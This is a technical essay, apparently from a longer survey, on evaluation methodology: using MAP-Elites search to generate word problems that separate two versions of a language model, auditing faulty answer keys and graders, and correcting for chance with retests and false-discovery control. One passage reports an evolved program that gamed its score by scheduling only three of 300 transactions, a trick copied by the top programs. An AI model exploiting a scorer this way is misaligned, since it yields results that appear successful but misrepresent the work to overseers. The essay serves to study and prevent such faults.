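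*DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) starts with math word problems generated from such templates and has a language model rewrite them. The templates come from GSM-Symbolic, which made them from GSM8K problems. The problems are kept in a MAP-Elites archive whose only axis is the setting of the story, such as professional or recreational. The language model can change the setting, insert irrelevant sentences or alter the calculation. The first two kinds of rewrite keep the parent's answer, but when the model alters the calculation, it has to solve the new problem itself.

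The purpose is to train a model rather than to compare two, so the score differs from a separation score. If a model answers a problem K times and a share p of the answers are right, the score is

K / (K − 1) × p(1 − p)

This is the panel variance computed over repeated answers from one model instead of answers from different models, plus a small correction for the limited number of answers. It favours problems the model solves about half the time.

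One of their examples shows how a rewrite can make a problem ambiguous. In the original problem, a fog bank takes 256 minutes to cover every 9 miles of a city that is 72 miles across, so covering the whole city takes 2,048 minutes. In the rewrite, the fog starts at 64 miles per 256 minutes and "decreases uniformly to half that speed" by the far side of the city. The stored answer is 384 minutes, which is right if the speed falls evenly over time. If it falls evenly over distance, the answer is about 399, so a model that reads the problem this way is marked wrong even if it calculates correctly.

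Röpke and colleagues measured how often this happens by evolving an archive for 100 rounds and having GPT-5 mini check the problems. It flagged 22% as invalid when Qwen2.5-7B changed only the settings, and 44% when Qwen2.5-7B could make all three kinds of change. Some of these flags will be mistakes, but even 11% invalid problems would be a lot for a test suite.

The same study's training results are a reason to tolerate some of this. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 77% of a harder set of GSM-Symbolic problems. Training on the rewritten problems raised this to 84%, while training on an archive whose new problems came only from the templates lowered it to 64%. The rewrites evidently contained variety that the templates lacked. That variety may or may not help to separate two versions, but a search over templates alone looks rather narrow.

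A compromise is to have the program produce the calculation and the answer, and a language model write only the story. A second program can then check that every number in the calculation appears in the story. This check catches a missing number but not a changed relation, such as "a third of the remaining loaves" becoming "a third of the loaves".

### Questions that two models answer differently

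Samvelyan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on trivia, an early example of searching for questions that two models answer differently. Their grid sorted questions by ten topics, four question words (who, what, when and where) and ten bands of length from 24 to 96 characters. It had 400 cells, as many as the word-problem grid.

The target was Llama 2-chat 7B, and the larger Llama 2-chat 70B supplied the reference answer. Both models are long out of date. A question scored 1 and entered the archive if a judge model rated it factual and objective and rated the larger model's answer better. Any other question scored 0.1 and could enter only an empty cell, to give later rewrites a starting point.

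The comparison was with a baseline that wrote each question from scratch instead of rewriting earlier ones.

| Method | Mean score | Coverage | Overlap in wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting earlier questions | 0.91 | 97% | 0.50 |
| Writing from scratch | 0.79 | 90% | 0.60 |

Self-BLEU measures overlap by how many word sequences the questions share, so a lower value means more variety. If the mean score covers only the filled cells, about 350 cells held a successful question with rewriting and about 275 without. The cells the baseline left empty were mainly those for short questions.

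Writing questions from scratch therefore achieved most of the result. Its 275 cells would already be a usable map of where the smaller model falls short. Llama 2 70B is ten times the size of the 7B model, so questions that only the larger one can answer were presumably common. Such questions will be rarer with two versions of one model, which ought to make good parent questions more valuable, but the experiment didn't test that.

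Three sample questions, all with the top score, show what the judge accepted. One asks for the name of the ship in *Moby-Dick*. The smaller model answered "USS Enterprise" and the larger one "Pequod", a clear difference in knowledge. Another asks where "the famous equation that measures the strength of a celestial body's gravitational pull" was first proposed. The smaller model answered "Galileo" and the larger "Cambridge". Only the larger model named a place, but the question doesn't identify an equation and hardly has a right answer.

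The scoring rule also favors the larger model, because that model's answer serves as the key. A question that the smaller model gets right and the larger one gets wrong can't score 1 unless the judge makes a mistake. Anyone who used version B's answers as the key for testing version A would be assuming that B is better, and the archive would appear to confirm it.

### Filling the cells directly

A language model can also write questions for a given cell without evolution. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes FLAME, a system that does this from textbooks. The books' parts and chapters form a two-level taxonomy, and FLAME writes multiple-choice questions for every chapter.

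FLAME writes the solution before the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a chain of intermediate results, each derived from earlier ones using a concept from the chapter, and then writes a question that the chain answers. Claude Opus 4.6 checks each step and each wrong option. Checking a worked solution is easier than solving the problem unaided. Questions that fail go back for repair, and FLAME drops those that still fail after a set number of attempts.

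The system produced 1,854 questions from 84 chapters for $515, or about 28 cents each. Experts solved random samples from the three resulting benchmarks and found wrong answer keys for 3 of 100 questions on machine learning, 0 of 80 on corporate finance and 0 of 22 on personal finance. The personal finance sample is too small to show that errors are rare, because even if 10% of the answer keys were wrong, about one in ten samples of that size would contain no errors.

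The experts also checked a second sample, made up of 88 questions that at least one of the two strongest models had answered incorrectly, and found 2 wrong answer keys. This sample is more relevant to a search for gaps because the two models can only disagree on questions that at least one of them got wrong. So a careful generator can keep the error rate low even among the questions most relevant to such a search, though FLAME did not select questions for large gaps.

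The questions cover the taxonomy almost evenly, as expected when the system writes a similar number for each chapter. They also separate a panel of 12 models fairly well. The panel ranged from small open models to the best commercial ones and included the two models that wrote and checked the questions. Separability, measured by mean absolute deviation, was 0.108 in machine learning, compared with 0.067 for the related part of the MMLU-Pro benchmark. It was 0.091 in corporate finance and 0.059 in personal finance, compared with 0.077 for the best existing test in each.

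FLAME filters questions by difficulty rather than by the gap between models. In early trials, nearly all the easy and medium questions were straightforward and separated the models poorly, so Islam and colleagues kept only the hard ones. This may be a poor choice for finding regressions, because it matters when a newer version of a model fails an easy question.

*YourBench* (2025) takes a similar approach with whatever documents the user supplies. Several language models write questions, each with quotations from the source supporting the answer. A program discards questions whose quotations don't match the text closely enough, then groups near-duplicates and keeps one from each group. Human raters judged about 85% of the remaining questions valid. The questions o3-mini wrote were 96% valid but repetitive, while Qwen2.5 32B's were the most varied but somewhat less valid. Using several models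 is a simple way to balance validity and variety.

### Evolution against filtering at equal cost

Direct generation becomes the simple baseline that MAP-Elites has to beat on the same budget if a filter keeps the fresh problem with the largest gap in each cell. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* for searches in which a language model writes programs, replaying 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks.

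Evolving a program took about six times as many tokens as writing one from scratch, because the prompt for a rewrite contains the current program and part of the archive. Earlier comparisons counted programs rather than tokens, so evolution used about six times as many tokens as independent sampling. When both used the same number of tokens, evolution's best result was at most 5% better than independent sampling's in 12 of 15 combinations of method and task, and slightly worse in one of those 12.

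The other three combinations all involved the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. Evolution was 23% to 28% better there. Oved and colleagues explain that editing a good arrangement of points keeps improving it for a long time, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good as an edit. They add that evolution was still improving when the comparison stopped, while sampling had mostly levelled off, so a larger budget would have favoured evolution.

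The sixfold cost wouldn't carry over to word problems. They are short, so a rewrite takes few extra tokens, and most of the budget goes to the answers from A and B. Even if a fresh problem cost as much as one answer and a rewrite cost six times that, with five answers from each version a fresh candidate would cost 11 units and a rewritten one 16. Writing fresh problems would then give the filter only 45% more candidates for the same money.

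The choice therefore depends on whether rewriting a problem with a large gap tends to produce another with a large gap. A pilot can settle this before a full search. It would rewrite 100 problems with large gaps and 100 with small ones, once each, and compare the gaps of the rewrites. If the two groups of rewrites have similar gaps, selecting parents by their gaps doesn't help, and fresh problems are the better choice. Fresh problems are also independent of one another, so a fault in one doesn't spread to others, and their average gap shows how A and B compare across the whole cell.

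None of these studies compares rewriting problems with generating fresh ones for two versions of one model. The trivia experiment favours rewriting, but its two models were much easier to separate. A sensible default is to spend the first half of the budget on fresh problems for every cell and start rewriting only if the pilot results support it.

### How a faulty case becomes an elite

Choosing the problems with the largest gap between A and B favours certain kinds of faulty problem, whichever method writes them. Each row of the table describes an invented case in which A and B are equally capable, or in which the less capable version appears to win.

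| Fault | What the versions do | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | both give the true answer | tie, with both marked wrong |
| Wrong answer key | A gives the true answer, B makes the same mistake as the key | B is ahead |
| Ambiguous question | A and B choose different readings | the version that shares the key's reading is ahead |
| Strict automatic grader | A writes "7", B writes "7.00" | A is ahead |
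| Judge model that favours long answers | both are right, and B explains at length | B is ahead |

The fault in the first row does little harm, because a test case with a gap of zero takes a cell only if the search finds nothing better. With the faults in the other rows, the gap can reach 1.0. Repeating the question doesn't expose these faults, because a version that always writes "7.00" will lose every time.

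*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports real examples of grading faults. One GSM8K problem asks for the total price of 20 popsicles and four ice cream bars. The automatic grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", although the question states its prices with two decimals. The same grader took the last number in a response as the answer, so a model that ended by restating a condition of the problem also failed. Faults like these can greatly change a model's ranking. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before correction and the second-highest afterwards.

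A fault in a test case can even reward the less capable model. In AIR-Bench, a safety test, one request in heavy slang uses "bird" for a woman. Models that wrote about actual birds did better than those that understood the slang.

Selection makes scoring errors worse because a program with a high score is more likely to become a parent. In one task that Oved and colleagues examined, a program had to schedule 300 transactions, and the best one scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three. In the worst run, the 69 best programs all used versions of the same trick. MAP-Elites picks parents at random from the archive, which slows this spread within a cell. But a faulty case can still produce children that inherit its fault and win neighbouring cells for the same reason.

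Röpke and colleagues saw a related effect. With the original Qwen2.5-7B, high-scoring problems were less likely to be invalid, so the score worked as a filter. After training, high-scoring problems were more likely to be invalid. They suspect that fewer new, correct problems are still difficult for a stronger model, so faulty ones make up more of the high scorers. The same could happen with A and B. If both solve almost every valid problem in a cell, an ambiguous problem may be the only one there with a large gap.

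Another result seems to point the other way, but the evidence is weak and it uses a different measure from the gap between versions. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had six models write test questions and measured how well the valid ones discriminate by their correlation with the models' total scores. Across only six writers, those with more rejected questions tended to produce less discriminating ones, with a correlation of −0.62. Without GPT-5 mini, the best writer by both measures, the correlation in the published figures shrinks to about −0.15. A fault that makes results erratic also lowers a question's correlation with total scores but can raise the gap between two particular versions.

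The expected damage depends on the error rate among the candidates. Suppose the search tests 20 candidates per cell, a tenth of the invalid ones produce a very large gap, and no valid one produces a gap as large. The table applies these assumptions to the error rates above.

| Candidates | Invalid | Cells whose elite is a fault |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME's machine-learning questions | 3% | 6% |
| *YourBench* after filtering | 15% | 26% |
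| Röpke and colleagues, setting changes only | 22% | 36% |
| Röpke and colleagues, all three changes | 44% | 59% |

The one-tenth figure is a guess, and valid problems with large gaps would replace faulty ones in some of these cells. But there won't be many such problems where A and B mostly tie. Even the low error rate of a carefully built benchmark would leave faulty problems in a noticeable share of the map.

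### What audits of existing benchmarks found

Questions written by people have faults too. An earlier team had marked 88 of 997 GSM8K problems as invalid, and the expert who worked with Truong and colleagues found 16 more. Some answer keys treat depreciation or percentage growth as if the same amount were lost or added each year. Others depend on unstated assumptions about timing or units. Both faults are likely in any large set of arithmetic word problems.

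Several audits in 2026 used models' responses to choose which questions to examine. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic model, had judge models review suspicious questions in a collection of Arabic benchmarks. At least two judges blamed an incorrect answer key for about half of the questions removed. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, had experts recheck questions that either almost no model or every model had answered correctly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked the multiple-choice questions that at most one model had answered correctly in several statistics exams, and found two incorrect answer keys in a high-school exam.

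| Audit | Questions | Faulty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues, GSM8K | 997 | 104 | 10.4% |
| *Jais 3*, Arabic benchmarks | 69,168 | 3,634 | 5.3% |
| *BioEVAL* | 380 | 21 | 5.5% |
| *Beyond Accuracy*, multiple-choice part of the high-school exam | 25 | 2 | 8.0% |
| Zheng and colleagues, model-written questions | 16,669 | 1,776 | 10.7% |

The rates aren't strictly comparable. The first four audits looked closely only at questions that had already been flagged, so they will have missed some faults. *BioEVAL*'s count of 21 includes 19 questions that were sent back for revision rather than removed. Zheng and colleagues' count of 1,776 includes every question rejected by automatic checks, including a judge model, and some may have been rejected only for formatting errors. The figure for the Arabic tests is an average of rates that range from 0.6% in a test of cultural knowledge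 to 18.2% in a medical one.

The count also depends on what qualifies as a fault. *BenchMarker* (2026) checked 12 multiple-choice benchmarks against 19 rules for writing exam questions, and estimated that in seven of them over 90% of the questions break at least two rules, though most of those questions presumably still have a right answer. Grading faults can outnumber all others. Truong and colleagues found about 30 invalid problems among the first 100 in GSM8K. The automatic grader caused roughly 28 of these, ambiguous wording caused one, and a wrong answer key caused one. A suite builder with time for only one improvement should probably fix the grader.

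### Four checks

The correct answer should come from something other than the models under test. For the word problems, it comes from the program that builds each calculation. FLAME derives it from a solution written in advance, and *YourBench* ties it to a quoted passage. The scoring rule needs the same care. Zheng and colleagues compare answers exactly where they can, then by numerical or symbolic equality, and use a judge model only for the rest. About 22% of their responses needed the judge. They leave out questions that none of these methods can score. For word problems, numerical comparison is enough, as long as "7", "7.00" and "$7" count as equal.

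A second model then answers the question without seeing the key. This complements a check like FLAME's, because a checker that reads the worked solution is given the question's intended meaning and can easily overlook another. If the second model's answer differs from the key, either the problem is faulty or the model is wrong. Discarding every such problem would remove the hardest valid ones, so a person should review any disputed problem that would otherwise enter the archive.

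The solver shouldn't be A, B or a close relative of either. If it interprets ambiguous problems the way B does, it will accept those that B wins and reject those that A wins, which biases the whole map towards B. Zheng and colleagues found that models performed differently on questions from their own family than on other questions, though usually only slightly.

In trials by Truong and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 reviewed those first 100 GSM8K problems along with the key and several models' responses. When it called a problem invalid, it was right 98% of the time. Reading the responses is particularly useful for finding grading faults, which don't show in the question or the key. The researchers' main method needs far more data, and they recommend using responses from 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. It flags a question when models that do well on the other questions are no more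 likely to get it right. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the 50 most suspicious questions had real faults.

People should read all the elites (at most 379). Islam and colleagues' experts took about 24 minutes per question, so 379 questions would take about 152 hours at that rate, but school arithmetic should go much faster. Reviewers should solve each problem before they see the key, as those experts did, and shouldn't know which version won. Otherwise they may be tempted to find fault with results they dislike.

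A language model can also repair a faulty case instead of deleting it, but the repair can introduce new flaws. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) reports that repairing questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, reduced the share with two or more writing flaws from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the revised questions had new flaws. A repaired case therefore has to go through all the checks again as a new candidate, including new answers from A and B.

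**Rejection of duplicates.** Near-copies of one test case can fill many cells with the same peculiarity. Samvelyan and colleagues filter out rewrites whose wording is too similar to their parent's. The filter discarded about 24% of rewrites in their main experiment, and without it, the overlap in wording across the archive rose from 0.42 to 0.79. Comparing wording isn't enough for word problems, because a rewrite can replace a bakery with a farm and keep the same calculation. The program should also compare the chains of operations.

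Comparing children only with their parents can also leave near-identical cousins in the archive. FLAME and *YourBench* both compare embeddings across all the questions in a group and drop those that are too similar. An archive of 379 elites has 71,631 pairs, which a computer can compare in moments. If the search kept the runners-up in each cell, the best one that isn't also a duplicate can replace a problem that was dropped.

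### The calls for 8,000 candidates

A search with 8,000 candidates tests 20 for each of the 400 cells. The table counts language model calls, assuming one call writes each problem and another checks it.

| Calls | One run per version | Five runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the problems | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Second solver, on every candidate | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Answers from A and B | 16,000 | 80,000 |
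| Total | 32,000 | 96,000 |

If the program writes the problems from parameters and supplies the answers, only the third row is left. If a judge model has to grade every response, that adds another 16,000 or 80,000 calls. The number can be higher, because judges are unreliable enough that people often query them several times per response. In most of Samvelyan and colleagues' experiments, each candidate took two calls to write, one to get the target's response, and four to judge.

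One run per version takes little compute, but it can only give a gap of −1, 0 or 1, and luck will decide many cells. The number of runs also affects when the second solver should check problems. It can check every problem before A and B answer it, so that they don't have to answer problems that fail, or it can check only problems that are about to enter the archive. If the 20 candidates in each cell arrived in random order and never tied, an average of 3.6 per cell would be the best so far when they arrived, so the second option would take about 1,400 checks for the 379 feasible cells.

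Suppose 22% of the candidates are invalid and the solver catches them all. With five runs per version, checking first takes 70,400 calls for checks and answers combined, while checking last takes about 81,400. With one run per version, checking first takes 20,480 calls and checking last takes 17,400. If only 3% of the candidates are invalid, checking last takes fewer calls in both cases. Either way, the check should come before a problem enters the archive, since a faulty elite can become a parent in the next round.

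## Telling real differences from chance

Checking the questions and answer keys removes faulty cases from the archive, but A may still have beaten B on a clear, correctly graded word problem only because of random variation in a few answers. MAP-Elites collects such lucky cases because each cell stores the highest of many noisy scores. Only a case that scores at least as high can then replace a lucky one.

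### A search that compares a model with itself

Suppose A and B are the same model under two names, and it solves every problem with probability 0.5. Suppose also that all 400 cells can be filled. The search tests 20 candidates in each cell and keeps the one on which A is furthest ahead.

With one run per version, the chance that A is right and B is wrong on a given candidate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The chance that this happens on at least one of a cell's 20 candidates is 1 − 0.75²⁰ = 0.997. So about 399 of the 400 cells will show the largest possible gap, even though the two models are identical.

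With five runs per model, a candidate has a 1 in 1,024 probability of giving a 5–0 result for A by chance, and such a result appears in about 8 cells. A lead for A of at least three answers has a probability of 56 in 1,024 and appears in about 270 cells. If the archive keeps absolute gaps, so that leads for B also count, a lead of at least three appears in about 361 cells.

| Runs per version | Average gap on the map | Cells with a gap of 0.5 or more | Responses |
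|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 399 | 16,000 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 270 | 80,000 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 137 | 160,000 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 9 | 320,000 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0 | 1,600,000 |

In every row, the expected gap on fresh runs is zero. The false gap shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs for every candidate.

Chance produces the most false differences when the success rate is 0.5, but easier problems don't eliminate them. If the model got every problem right 95% of the time, a search with one run per version would still show A ahead in about 249 cells.

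### How much single answers vary

On most test cases, a model's result is much more predictable than a coin toss. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark on land changes seen by satellite, reports three runs over 226 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 was right in some runs and wrong in others on 13 of the questions. The much weaker GPT-6 Luna had mixed results on 100.

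However, a few unpredictable problems are enough to fill a map, because the search selects for them. Suppose the two identical versions always agree on most problems, but each has an even chance of passing or failing the other 6%. With one run each, A still appears ahead in about 104 cells. If 20% of problems are this unpredictable, as Zhou's figures might suggest, the number rises to about 257. With five runs each, the number of cells with a lead of three or more is about 25 in the 6% case and 79 in the 20% case.

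Benchmark totals can be stable even when results on individual tasks vary by chance. *Jais 3* ran its models three times on each benchmark, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in another, yet it solved 35 of the 128 tasks in only some of their eight runs. Lucky and unlucky answers largely cancel in a total, but an elite is a single case that the search chose for its extreme result.

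Judge models add the same kind of noise. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, had a judge score three models' responses five times. No model's total score changed by more than 0.0017 between runs, but 10% to 14% of individual responses didn't get the same score every time.

Some variation affects a whole run at once. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, collected 50 answers to every prompt from four older open models. On GSM8K's 1,319 problems, the best and worst single runs of Llama 3.1 8B were 18.6 points apart. If each answer varied independently, the spread should have been about four points at most, so something must have gone wrong with entire runs. A suite builder should therefore mix the requests to A and B in the same session. If A's server malfunctions for an afternoon and B's answers come from another day, B will seem better on every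 problem tested that afternoon.

Models can also differ in how much their answers vary, and that difference can be worth finding. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%) when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Models within two points of each other on single tries can be up to 12 points apart in reliability, and a new version could become less reliable while its single-try accuracy barely changes.

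Their exam also shows how easily questions can pass a filter by chance. A seed question qualified only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. If every model had a 97% chance of answering correctly on each try, a question would still pass this filter 46% of the time.

### Why the winner's score is too high

The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, a bias called the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measures this bias on public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test with 500 tasks, it estimates that the leaders' score of 79.2% is 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that. Luck affects an elite's score far more, because that score averages five or ten runs of one problem rather than results on 500 tasks.

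*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies a closer parallel to the competition inside one cell. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite whenever it scored better on a small set of questions. In their pre-registered study, the final score on that set exceeded accuracy on unused questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

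How much of a winner's lead is real depends on how much the candidates truly differ. In a simplified version of Hu and Tang's model, with independent errors and normally distributed differences, the real share is

s² / (s² + e²)

where s² is the variance of the candidates' true gaps and e² is the variance that chance adds. Suppose the true gaps in a cell average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, so s² is 0.01. When success rates are near one half, e² is about 0.5 divided by the number of runs. Five runs give 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.1), or 9%, so a problem with a measured gap of 0.6 has an expected true gap of only about 0.05. With 50 runs, half of a measured gap is real.

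In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead over the average rewrite was real.

Lucky elites also block better cases. Suppose a coin-toss problem holds a cell with a 5–0 result, and the search then finds a problem that A solves 90% of the time and B 40% of the time. This difference is large and useful, but the new problem has less than a 5% chance of also scoring 5–0. If MAP-Elites requires a strictly higher score, the new problem can never take the cell, because 5–0 is already the highest possible score.

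### Re-running elites during the search

Robotics researchers ran into this problem early, since a simulated robot may walk well once and fall over the next time. *MAP-Elites for Noisy Domains by Adaptive Sampling* (Justesen, Risi and Mouret, 2019) proposed doing extra runs only when a new candidate competes with a cell's current elite. The candidate can replace the elite only if it still leads after as many runs as the elite has had. Each time a candidate loses, the elite gets one more run, so elites that survive many challenges are measured more accurately.

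For two identical versions, the start of such a search might look like this, with each run taking one answer from A and one from B:

1. Problem X enters an empty cell because A is right and B is wrong, for a gap of 1.
2. Problem Y ties and loses to X. X gets a second run, which is a tie, and its average gap falls to 0.5.
3. Problem Z has a gap of 1 on its first run. X has had two runs, so Z gets another, in which only B is right. Its average is now 0, and it loses.
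4. X gets a third run, in which only B is right. Its average gap is now 0 too.

Ordinary MAP-Elites would have used half as many responses and left X on the map with a gap of 1.

Justesen and colleagues had mixed results with their method. On an artificial test function with noisy scores, it achieved a higher total quality than testing every candidate 1, 10 or 100 times. When the features were noisy too, testing each candidate 100 times seemed to work best. On a simulated walking robot, 10 tests per candidate seemed to work best, but they ran that experiment only once, so the ranking is weak evidence.

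Noisy features also cause a problem when a re-run shows that an elite belongs in a different cell. Moving it would leave its old cell empty, so Justesen and colleagues store several runners-up in each cell. Word problems have this problem only if a judge model assigns them to cells.

*Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020) introduced Deep-Grid, which lets a new candidate replace an older one even if the new one's measured score is lower. A candidate that scored well by luck therefore can't keep its place indefinitely. To favour quality, each cell stores 32 candidates, and those with higher scores are more likely to become parents.

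Extract-ME, from *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025), seems the easiest approach to adapt to language models. It reserves a quarter of each round's evaluations for re-running stored candidates, favours the best ones in each cell, and combines the new results with the old. It can run all of a round's evaluations at once, whereas adaptive sampling has to wait for one result before choosing the next run. Flageat and colleagues compared it with five other methods on simulated robot tasks, with ten repetitions each. It at least matched the best of them on every task and beat them all on the one with a four-legged robot. Ordinary MAP-Elites was among the worst throughout. Adaptive sampling did well on a simple arm, but on the harder tasks it used so many runs for re-testing that it explored too little.

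A quarter of the 80,000-response budget for the word problems would be 20,000, enough for 25 extra runs per version in each of the 400 cells. The remaining 60,000 would cover 15 new candidates per cell instead of 20, at five runs per version. That looks like a good trade. However, the robots in these experiments really did differ in quality, so the search had real differences to find. Where A and B are equally good on every problem in a cell, re-running shrinks the false gap, but the cell still keeps whichever problem has shown the largest gap by chance so far.

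For this reason, researchers in this field don't trust the archive that a search returns, and call it "illusory". Flageat and colleagues judged each method by a corrected archive, which they built by re-evaluating each solution up to 512 times and placing it again according to the new results. In the example with identical versions and five runs, the QD-score would be about 229 before correction, but its expected value on fresh runs is zero.

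### Subtracting a margin for uncertainty

When candidates have had different numbers of runs, comparing their average gaps favours those with the fewest. A lower confidence bound corrects for this by subtracting a margin that shrinks as runs accumulate. One simple version adds one right and one wrong answer to each model's record and then computes

a − b − 1.645 × √[(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) / (n + 2)]

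where a and b are the adjusted shares of right answers and n is the number of real runs per version. The added answers matter because without them a 5–0 result would appear to have no uncertainty at all.

| Right answers | Runs per version | Gap | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1, B 0 | 1 | 1.0 | −0.30 |
| A 4, B 1 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| A 5, B 0 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.41 |
| A 30, B 15 | 50 | 0.3 | 0.13 |

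The bound requires no extra responses, and it correctly ranks 30 against 15 above 4 against 1. It helps little when every candidate gets five runs, because the ranking barely changes. It also treats each problem as if it were the only one tested. Even if the versions were identical, the 8 cells with a 5–0 result would have a lower bound of 0.41.

### A retest on fresh runs

The most reliable remedy is to stop the search, discard the scores that chose the elites, and have A and B answer every elite again. The new gap is unbiased because luck in the old runs doesn't affect it. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so a retest also needs enough runs.

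The number of runs per version needed to tell success rates p and q apart is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 95 runs.

| Success rates | Runs per version | Responses for 400 elites |
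|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 7 | 5,600 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 21 | 16,800 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 95 | 76,000 |
| 0.99 and 0.95 | 282 | 225,600 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 389 | 311,200 |

(The formula is only a rough guide where it gives very few runs.)

The runs in the 0.6 and 0.4 row take about as much compute as a whole search with five runs per version. If the archive holds only problems that A appeared to win, a one-sided test is enough, because the search fixed the direction of the difference before the fresh runs began. That lowers the requirement to about 75 runs.

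Testing 400 cells at the 5% level will also produce about 20 false findings even if A and B are identical. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among the cells declared different. It sorts the cells from smallest to largest p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. To keep the false share to 10%, it finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.1 × k / 400 and declares the first k cells different. If 30 cells pass, their p-values are all at most 0.0075, and about three of them are expected to be false findings.

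This stricter threshold makes real differences harder to detect. At a level of 0.0075, telling 0.6 from 0.4 takes about 149 runs per version instead of 95. Keeping the chance of any false cell among the 400 to 5% would take about 263. A developer can tolerate a few false entries in a list of problems to investigate, so it makes more sense to control their share than to try to prevent them all.

The measured gaps of the cells that pass the retest are again too high, because a cell is more likely to pass when chance raises its measured gap. Suppose a problem's true gap is 0.2. With 95 fresh runs at the 5% level, the measured gap averages about 0.23 among retests that pass. With only 20 fresh runs, a measured gap has to exceed 0.31 to pass, so the average among passing retests is about 0.40, twice the true value. To learn how large a regression is, and not just whether it exists, a developer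 needs either many runs in the retest or another set of runs after it.

A suite builder can also use the whole procedure to compare model A with itself, keeping the same budget and retest. Any cells that pass are false findings, so counting them shows how many the procedure produces when the models don't differ. This can expose problems that the formulas ignore, such as a server that behaves differently from one session to the next.

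### Pooling several problems changes the question

The nearly one hundred runs used for one problem could instead cover 19 problems with five runs each, but testing several problems together does not show whether A beats B on a particular one. The table assumes success rates near one half and true gaps that vary between problems with a standard deviation of 0.2. The last column gives the standard error of the measured gap.

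| Question | Runs per version | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Is A better on this problem? | 95 on one problem | 0.07 |
| Is A better on average on these 19 problems? | 5 on each | 0.07 |
| Is A better on average on problems of this kind? | 5 on each of 19 random problems | 0.09 |
| Is A better on average on problems of this kind? | 1 on each of 95 random problems | 0.08 |

A claim about a kind of problem is more uncertain than a claim about only the problems tested, because another random sample of problems would have had a different average gap. Zhou and colleagues found that treating all runs as independent made the uncertainty intervals for a model's score about half as wide as they should have been for new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for the problems tested. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking couldn't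 be told apart.

Zhou and colleagues also found that even unlimited repeated runs would have narrowed the typical model's interval for new problems by only 14%. By contrast, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that averaging repeated answers greatly improved many of his comparisons. These results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues measured one model's score, which depends heavily on how hard the sampled problems are, while Wang compared two models on the same questions. Hard questions lower both scores, so much of the variation from question difficulty cancels, and randomness in the answers makes up more of what remains. Temperature also matters. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature, which makes answers less random. On one coding benchmark, Wang found that question sampling mattered more at a temperature of 0.2 and answer randomness mattered more at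 0.8.

Comparing two versions of one model should be closer to Wang's situation. One of his examples compares two models trained from the same starting point on SWE-bench Verified, where the error from sampling questions was about a sixth of the error from randomness in the models' answers. With that ratio, five runs on each of 19 problems would give a standard error only about 5% larger than one run on each of 95. Repeating problems is therefore the better use of money if a person has to check every new one, but 95 different problems are still preferable for generated arithmetic, where making another takes almost no effort.

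The pooled problems have to be a random sample from the cell, so they shouldn't include elites or their rewrites. Like any score for a whole set, a pooled test also misses real differences that cancel out across problems.

Retesting each elite and pooling random problems therefore answer separate questions. Doing both at 95 runs per version takes 152,000 responses for a 400-cell grid and 38,000 for a 10 × 10 grid.

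## Testing the suite on models that the search never used

A retest on fresh runs can confirm that A beats B on a stored problem, but not that the problem also separates other models. Separating other models often matters more, because the developer may already be working on version C by the time the suite is ready.

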